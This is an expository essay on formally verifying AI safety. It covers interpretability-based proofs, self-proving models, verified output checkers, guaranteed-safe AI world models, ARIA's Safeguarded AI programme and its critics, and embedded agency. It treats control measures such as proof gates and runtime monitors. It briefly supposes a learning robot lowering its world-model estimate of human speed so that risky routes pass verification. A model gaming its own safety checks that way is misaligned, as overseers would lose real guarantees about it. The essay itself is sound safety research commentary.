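A verifier that treats the weights as arbitrary numbers cannot use whatever method the network has learned. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out that method from the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. Their proofs concern the network's accuracy over all inputs rather than its robustness to small changes in a single input.

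"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them is feasible and proves its exact accuracy. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that would still guarantee a high accuracy.

The models use a simple method. A model gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets most of its attention. If the largest number is 50 and the next largest is 47, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the worst about it and needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Other proofs use more of this explanation of how the models work and check even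 less.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less work than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies in this way. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations of the model led to better guarantees.

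The guarantees fall because every explanation leaves something out. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a sum as large as 1. Errors like this compound from one part of the network to the next and can soon make the guarantee worthless. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, for models that were almost always right.

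Gross and colleagues also had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to derive a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one set of features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer,

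where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to 59. On small language models that write children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for one type of layer taken by itself but none for a whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A change to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, and made the description about 20% less accurate.

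Features that people can read may also describe the model poorly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst case, a layer of GPT-2, the two sets overlapped by only 27%. The researchers then used a verifier to bound the difference between the readable features and the real layer for every combination of synonyms. Retraining the features with the verifier's help reduced this bound by about 90% in one layer. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because one-word substitutions changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

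### Estimates that assume no hidden pattern

In the example with 100 small terms, we could prove a much better bound if we could show that their signs follow no pattern. But such claims are notoriously hard to prove. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares them to the claim that the digits of π behave as if they were random, for which a proof has long seemed out of reach.

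ARC therefore drops the requirement of proof. A *heuristic explanation* treats quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason they are related, and then corrects the estimate. For the 100 terms, it would give a typical total of about 0.1, whereas a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this idea to networks like the one in the code above, with random weights. They wanted the network's average output over random inputs, which people normally estimate by running many inputs. Their method runs none:

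1. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs.
2. At each layer it calculates the average value of every neuron. More accurate versions also track how neurons vary together, first in pairs and then in larger groups.
3. It leaves out the more complicated relationships, on the assumption that they are small.
4. At the last layer, it returns the average.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

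The method was especially good at estimating rare events. Sampling about 5,700 random inputs is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below one in 5,700. With the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues' method had a typical error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer. An agent that rewrites itself many times would need this accuracy, because the risk from each rewrite must be tiny to keep the total risk low, and ordinary testing can hardly measure risks that small.

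These results are for random networks, however, and the method does not account for the structure that training gives a network's weights. Wu and colleagues expect a method for trained networks to need a record of the training. They also consider networks designed by an adversary an unsolved case. A heuristic estimate would not satisfy a proof gate anyway, because an undiscovered pattern can make the estimate badly wrong.

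ARC's plan depends on two assumptions, according to *Returning to ARC*. One is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which ARC's director thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

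### Moving the knowledge into ordinary code

Another response is to avoid running the network. Tegmark's short talk *Provably Safe AI* (2025) proposes using the most powerful networks only to discover algorithms. AI would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary programs with proofs, and people would run only those programs. These programs would be the proof-carrying code of his earlier plan with Omohundro.

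Tegmark observes that cats cannot write any of their knowledge as code, while people can write a modest part of theirs. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can write as code. If so, more capable AI could be easier to control. He supports the proposal with AI's success rates at vericoding, but those rates do not show how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into a program.

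The transformers that find the largest of four numbers are an ideal case. Once we know what they do, we can replace them with the one-line program max(a, b, c, d). A proof that this program is right for every input takes a few lines, whereas the proof about the network takes 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

This works because "return the largest number" is an exact specification. For a network that recognises cats, we could copy all the weights into a program and prove that it gives the same answers as the network, but the program would make the same mistakes and be just as hard to understand. Tegmark gives the example of a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, where equations describe much of what the rocket must do. Extraction seems promising for tasks like that, and for the parts of an agent that search for proofs or plan routes. We have much less reason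 to expect it to work for vision or conversation, where nobody has an exact specification to prove the new program against.

### Proving each answer instead of the network

Developers can also leave the network unverified and verify a small program that checks its outputs. The heater's cap works this way, as does the judge program that Melo and colleagues propose, which replaces unacceptable outputs with a harmless default. For harder tasks, the network can supply evidence that makes its answer easy to check.

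Suppose we ask a network for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and it answers 6. It also gives two further numbers, −1 and 3. The checker does three short calculations:

1. 84 = 14 × 6, so 6 divides 84.
2. 30 = 5 × 6, so 6 divides 30.
3. (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left side, so it also divides 6.

So 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. No evidence could make this checker accept a wrong answer. An answer of 12 would fail because 12 does not divide 30. An answer of 3 would pass the first two steps but always fail the last, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is divisible by 6. We do not need to know how the network found its answer, or whether it is usually right.

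Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, generalise this to *self-proving models*. After giving an answer, the model responds to a series of questions from a verifier, which then accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier may choose its questions at random. Two separate guarantees are involved:

- *Soundness* belongs to the verifier. For every input, every wrong answer and every possible model, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. This holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works.
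- *Verifiability* belongs to the model. If somebody draws inputs from a given distribution, the model convinces the verifier with probability at least β.

Together these imply that the model is right at least β − s of the time. But the guarantee about each individual answer is more useful, because a model that scores 90% on algebra tests may still get a given question wrong, and a sound verifier will almost certainly reject that wrong answer.

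Amit and colleagues train such models in two ways. The model either learns from transcripts of successful exchanges with the verifier, or answers questions by itself and learns from the attempts the verifier accepts. They tested the methods on a simple arithmetic task, finding greatest common divisors, and the best model convinced the verifier 96% of the time, according to Papernotes' summary of their work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. In the other 4% of cases, the user gets no verified answer but is not misled.

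In theory, this approach covers every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In practice, someone has to define the right answer exactly and write a verifier for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes this dependence on hand-written verifiers as a limitation and trains networks to act as verifiers instead. That could extend the method to tasks nobody can specify exactly, but a trained verifier is also a network, so its soundness is as hard to prove as any other property of a network.

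### What a verified checker guarantees

Suppose an agent can act only through a checker, and somebody has proved that the checker passes only outputs that meet a specification S. Then every action the agent takes meets S. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds however the network was trained and whatever goal it has learned.

This makes a checker well suited to an agent that modifies itself, because nobody can yet prove that a large network keeps a safety property through retraining. With a verified checker, the agent may replace all its weights as long as the new version still acts only through the same checker. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, just as it was not for the heater's fixed test.

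The guarantee assumes that the checker runs as written, on hardware the agent cannot alter, and that the agent has no other way to act. Amit and colleagues likewise assume that their verifier runs in a trustworthy environment. These assumptions concern the whole system, so engineers have to establish them separately.

A checker also does not make the network useful. If the network gets worse, the checker may reject nearly everything, and the agent will then mostly take the default action, which needs its own safety argument.

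Finally, the guarantee covers only what is written in S. A checker that tests one heater setting at a time does not limit how often the setting changes. Adding a rule for that is easy, but writing one that rejects bad medical advice or a harmful plan is much harder, because whether these do harm depends on facts outside the program. Even for the cap, the proof shows only that the number sent to the heater is at most 100. The temperature of the house also depends on the heater, the walls and the weather.

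## Can safety in the physical world be stated and proved?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications about a system's inputs and outputs, such as the heater's cap, from specifications about outcomes, such as how warm the house gets. A proof about outcomes has to start from a description of the world in which the outputs take effect, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that description.

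### A robot that must never injure anyone

Suppose a household robot must carry things around without ever injuring anyone. "Injure" is too vague to prove anything about, so we require instead that the robot be at rest whenever it touches a person.

The robot drives at speed v and brakes as soon as a person comes within distance d. Let τ be the delay before the brakes act, a the rate at which they slow the robot, and w the fastest speed at which a person moves. The robot then needs τ + v/a seconds to stop. In that time it travels vτ + v²/(2a), and a person walking towards it covers at most w(τ + v/a). So the property holds if

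d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a) + w(τ + v/a).

With v = 0.5 m/s, τ = 0.1 s, a = 1 m/s² and w = 2 m/s, the right side is 1.375 metres, so a braking distance of 1.4 metres is enough. A proof checker could confirm this in an instant. To conclude that the robot never injures anyone, we also have to assume all of the following:

1. The robot runs the code we verified, on a processor that executes it correctly, and nobody has altered either.
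2. The brakes always act within 0.1 seconds.
3. The sensors detect every person within 1.4 metres, including a child under a blanket.
4. The brakes slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² on every floor, with every load, for as long as the robot is in use.
5. Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s.
6. Nobody is within 1.4 metres when the robot sets off.
7. A robot at rest cannot injure anyone, and neither can anything it carries, drops or leaves behind.

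Several of these assumptions are false in an ordinary home. A child running at 4 m/s raises the required distance to about 2.6 metres, and a wet floor that halves the braking raises it to 2.5 metres. The robot can handle both cases by braking earlier. The last assumption is much harder to correct, because people trip over stationary objects, and a robot that never bumps into anyone may still bring someone the wrong medicine.

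### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that make such assumptions explicit. Each has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the robot, the world model consists of the limits on timing, sensing, braking and walking speed, and the verifier checks the inequality.

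The verifier can approve individual outputs, as the proof-gated agent's checker does, so nobody has to understand how the AI works. But the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should be conservative where it cannot be exact.

If we know the odds of an uncertain event, a world model can include them. When the odds are unknown, a situation economists call *Knightian* uncertainty, the model can list the possibilities, and the proof must then cover every one. The limit of 2 m/s is an example of the second approach, because it allows a person to walk in any direction and change course at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, since a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and readable would amount to a general AI.

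They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
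| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated attacks based on outputs |
| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
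| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, aimed at likely weak points |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The heater's cap has a world model at level 5, because the number it returns is at most 100 whatever the world is like. The robot's verifier reaches level 10, but its specification is only at level 3. Its world model is also at level 3, provided that experts have checked the limits. A better proof would not make up for these low levels. If the sensors miss the child under the blanket, the robot hits the child even though the inequality is true.

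### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put this framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds research. David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. Nora Ammann, another coauthor of the framework, succeeded him. According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a world model and a specification.

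The plan had three parts. The first was a set of languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of these languages. The second was an £18 million grant for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning. The third was a set of applications, such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams had funding for these by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

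ARIA cancelled the machine-learning grant in late 2025 and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. By then he thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

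ARIA then dropped the second round of physical applications but let the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that those applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general chat service. That aim assumed that companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, which they had not done. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

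A revised plan of May 2026 made cybersecurity the programme's first area of application. ARIA is backing eight projects in this area with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA asks such teams for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties under a stated threat model, which lists what an attacker can do. A separate team attacks each verified system. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will invite further applications before then.

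The tools are still meant to cover physical systems. Ammann doubts that anyone could find an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes *neural certificates* instead. A classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number, much like an energy level. If the controller always lowers that number until the system reaches its target, the system must settle there. A neural network can search for a suitable function, and a smaller, trusted checker can test whether it works.

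One team has modelled the supply of medicines after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. But ARIA gave up the planned demonstrations in physical industries because AI was advancing quickly, before anyone could learn whether they would succeed. The decision is therefore not evidence that the world models had failed.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because much of a program's environment consists of other programs, which we can describe exactly. It also has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attack on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But the attackers were trying to break into the software, so we learn little from their failure about whether anyone could prove that a helicopter will not crash.

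### Approximate physics and missing data

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the best-known critique of these plans, argues that the physical world is too messy to reduce to a system of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI mostly dismiss them.

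Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the complaint that models are only approximate. The most useful is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. The proof about the robot needs only a lower limit on how well its brakes work, not a theory of friction. They also argue that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just makes those beliefs explicit so that a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, though the model may still be wrong.

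They also answer, less convincingly, that if AI becomes dangerous in the most worrying ways, good enough world models must be possible. Those scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. But an attacker needs to predict only the one plan it intends to use, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan an attacker might choose. Somebody could know enough biology to make one virus more dangerous without knowing enough to recognise all dangerous viruses.

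In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro replied that we can design systems so that their safety is provable, and don't have to verify whatever systems already exist. A robot designer can do this by making the robot slow, light and soft. If it weighs 2 kilograms and moves at 0.5 m/s, its kinetic energy is a quarter of a joule, and a collision would probably do no harm even if the brakes failed. But nobody can redesign the human body or the weather to make proofs easier. Another commenter, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, still found the proposals Dickson criticises wildly unrealistic.

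Omohundro also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would lead to a rapid increase in safety applications. AI has since proved research-level theorems, including the local smoothing conjecture. Better provers have made software much easier to verify, but we do not learn from them how the robot's brakes perform on a wet floor.

Missing data are the more serious difficulty in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even with a perfect theory of physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow a generous margin for error. One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before synthesis and verifies that each one's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says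 that proposals like this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that about 40% of human RNA is still unexplained, and that the proofs would also require quantum chemistry.

The best reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds is to prove a narrower claim. For example, a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, since this only requires comparing each requested sequence with the list. It would not stop a new pathogen, which is what people fear most from advanced AI. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are therefore right about the ambitious version of the proposal, but limited guarantees like this one are still worth having.

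### Harm that nobody can define

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is so hard to formalise the specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. Even with complete information, people disagree about whether advice is harmful in borderline cases.

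A common workaround is to choose a *proxy*, something measurable that usually goes along with what we want. For the household robot, the proxy might be the number of falls per month. But an AI that works hard to lower that number could do so by keeping people in their chairs. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proxy that works for a weak planner may therefore fail as the planner becomes more capable.

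Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that can be satisfied completely. A robot could always do more to achieve "as few falls as possible", but it could fully satisfy "the robot causes a fall with probability below one in a million per year". The word "causes" matters because people also fall in homes without robots. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. A robot could meet that limit by confining people to their chairs, so a second specification would have to protect their freedom to move.

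Sometimes we can specify a whole system even though we cannot specify its parts. Nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much clearer. A proof that the car meets this goal still needs an assumption about how often its cameras miss a pedestrian, and that figure has to come from tests.

A proof-based method has nothing to prove without a definition of harm. Proponents of such methods argue that this difficulty is not peculiar to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. This is only partly true. Developers can train a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers without defining harm, and the result is usually helpful, though it comes with no guarantee.

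AI could help people write better definitions, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, but people would still have to decide which one is right. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One of his results is that even simplified forms of checking one's own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. As with Rice's theorem, a designer can respond by choosing easier cases. This works for a braking rule, but choosing an easier meaning of "harm" would change what we are trying to prevent.

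### Hardware that fails and proofs that expire

A verified program can still fail if the machine does not behave as the proof assumes. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts, which it has no permission to access. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses of this kind.

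In reply, Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware, with sensors, memory and processors that each come with a proof based on physics. A chip could also detect tampering and erase its secret keys so that a thief could not use them, but Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs against every physically possible form of tampering as an open problem. Ammann observes that anyone who relies on somebody else's proof also needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

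Engineers guard against ordinary faults by duplicating parts. If each of two brakes fails once in 10,000 hours of use and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. But a wet floor weakens both brakes at once, so they may fail together far more often. The independence of the failures is therefore another claim about the world that needs evidence.

A proof may also stop applying because the world changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot takes one step per second and ε is one in a million:

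| Time in use | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 30 days | 7% |

The robot may be much safer than this, since a mistaken model often does no harm, but the proof doesn't support a stronger claim. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose approving a system for a limited time only, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. While it runs, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model allows, and a backup controller takes over if the two don't match. A household robot can usually stop where it is, but a self-driving car needs a backup that can drive it to the side of the road.

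This is a good answer when errors show up before they cause harm, as with worn brakes. It is much weaker against harm that is irreversible by the time anyone notices it, such as the release of a virus. An agent that learns adds another risk, because it may try to update the world model. If the robot could lower its estimate of how fast people move, it could make almost any route provably safe. Changes to the world model therefore need a separate check, and no proof inside the old model can show that the new one describes the world better.

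### When the world model contains the agent

Because the household robot is part of the household, a complete world model would have to predict the robot's actions to predict what will happen in a narrow corridor. But the robot's next move depends on what the verifier approves, and the verifier's approval depends on what the world model predicts. This is a physical form of the self-reference that arose when agents reasoned about their own proofs.

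One obstacle is that a robot is smaller than the world it must reason about. A robot with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states. A house that contains the robot and one lamp has at least twice as many, so the robot cannot have a separate memory state for each state of the house. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such *embedded* agents with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can hold all of it in mind. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an ideal agent, is also outside its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, but no program can compute AIXI, so no environment it considers contains an agent like AIXI.

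An agent can become confidently wrong if none of the theories it considers is true. Suppose it believes that a coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "80%" by four, and each tail divides them by four. A surplus of ten heads or ten tails would be ordinary after 100 tosses, and would leave the agent favouring a false theory by about a million to one. A world model that consists of a learned set of theories, each with a probability, could fail in the same way, which is a strong reason to prefer wide limits to precise odds.

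Prediction is even harder when the agent reacts to it. Suppose two identical robots approach each other in the corridor, and each tries to take the side the other doesn't. If a predictor announces that robots of this kind take the north side, each will expect the other to go north and will take the south side, making the prediction false.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, are an idealised solution. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may flip coins and may also consult the oracle. If we consider only programs that always finish, the rules are:

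- If the probability is above p, the oracle says yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle says no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each robot asks an oracle whether going north offers a better chance of avoiding the other robot, and goes north if the answer is yes. Let q be the probability of a yes. If q were above ½, the other robot would probably go north, so south would be better and the oracle would always have to answer no, which contradicts q being above ½. The reverse argument rules out q below ½. So q is exactly ½, the two sides are equally good, and the oracle can answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers is consistent in this way for all programs at once. The method is closely related to Christiano's earlier one for a system that describes its own probabilities.

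An agent with such an oracle can reason about a world that contains itself and others like it, but this does not make it safe. The robots' predictions are perfectly accurate, yet they choose the same side half the time. Agents with reflective oracles can also put off pressing a button forever, as in the procrastination paradox discussed earlier.

No one can build such an oracle, because no program can calculate the odds of its answers, even roughly. Suppose one could. By Kleene's theorem, we could then write a program d that calculates the odds of the oracle answering yes to "does d output 1 with probability greater than ½?" and outputs 0 if those odds are better than even, and 1 otherwise. If d outputs 1, the oracle must always answer yes, so d would have output 0. If d outputs 0, the oracle must always answer no, so d would have output 1. Both cases are contradictions. The robots avoid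 this problem because each gets a single random answer and never learns the odds.

For a finite set of programs with time limits, a computer can work out suitable answers in advance. This generally takes more time than the programs have, so the agents cannot do the calculation themselves.

Engineers can usually avoid the problem by not predicting what the agent will do. The braking proof covers every route the planner could choose and everything the people nearby might do in response, as long as they stay within the speed limit. This is another application of the Vingean principle. The approach makes the robot too cautious. If two people are chatting in the corridor, it will wait at a distance because, under the model, either of them could rush at it.

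### Where usable specifications exist

Engineers already routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. They specify that a drone must stay inside a safe region or that a robot must avoid collisions, and similar specifications exist for software in medical devices. The table compares such tasks with others that people would like AI to do.

| Task | Is there a usable specification? | What is missing |
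|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone in a safe region | Yes | Reliable limits on wind and sensor errors |
| Allow logins only with valid credentials | Yes | Protection against attacks outside the threat model |
| Refuse to make DNA on a list of pathogens | Yes | Any protection against new pathogens |
| Translate a program from C to Rust | In simple cases | A full statement of what the old program should do |
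| Drive in listed traffic situations | Partly | A dependable way to notice unlisted situations |
| Help in the home without causing harm | No | A definition of harm and a model of the people |
| Give medical advice | No | An adequate model of the human body |
| Stabilise the climate | No | A model of how the climate would respond |

Driving is a middle case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian could take priority over staying in the lane. The full rulebook applies in situations that engineers have modelled. In other situations, the car has to meet only a smaller set of core rules, based on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

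The household robot could use the same arrangement. Its braking rule would apply everywhere, and stricter rules would apply to the tasks its designers have analysed, such as carrying a hot pan. These rules would make the robot safer in ways that its owners could check. But Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a household robot includes the instruction "ensure that no harm comes to humans", and nobody has yet written a specification of that instruction that a verifier could use.
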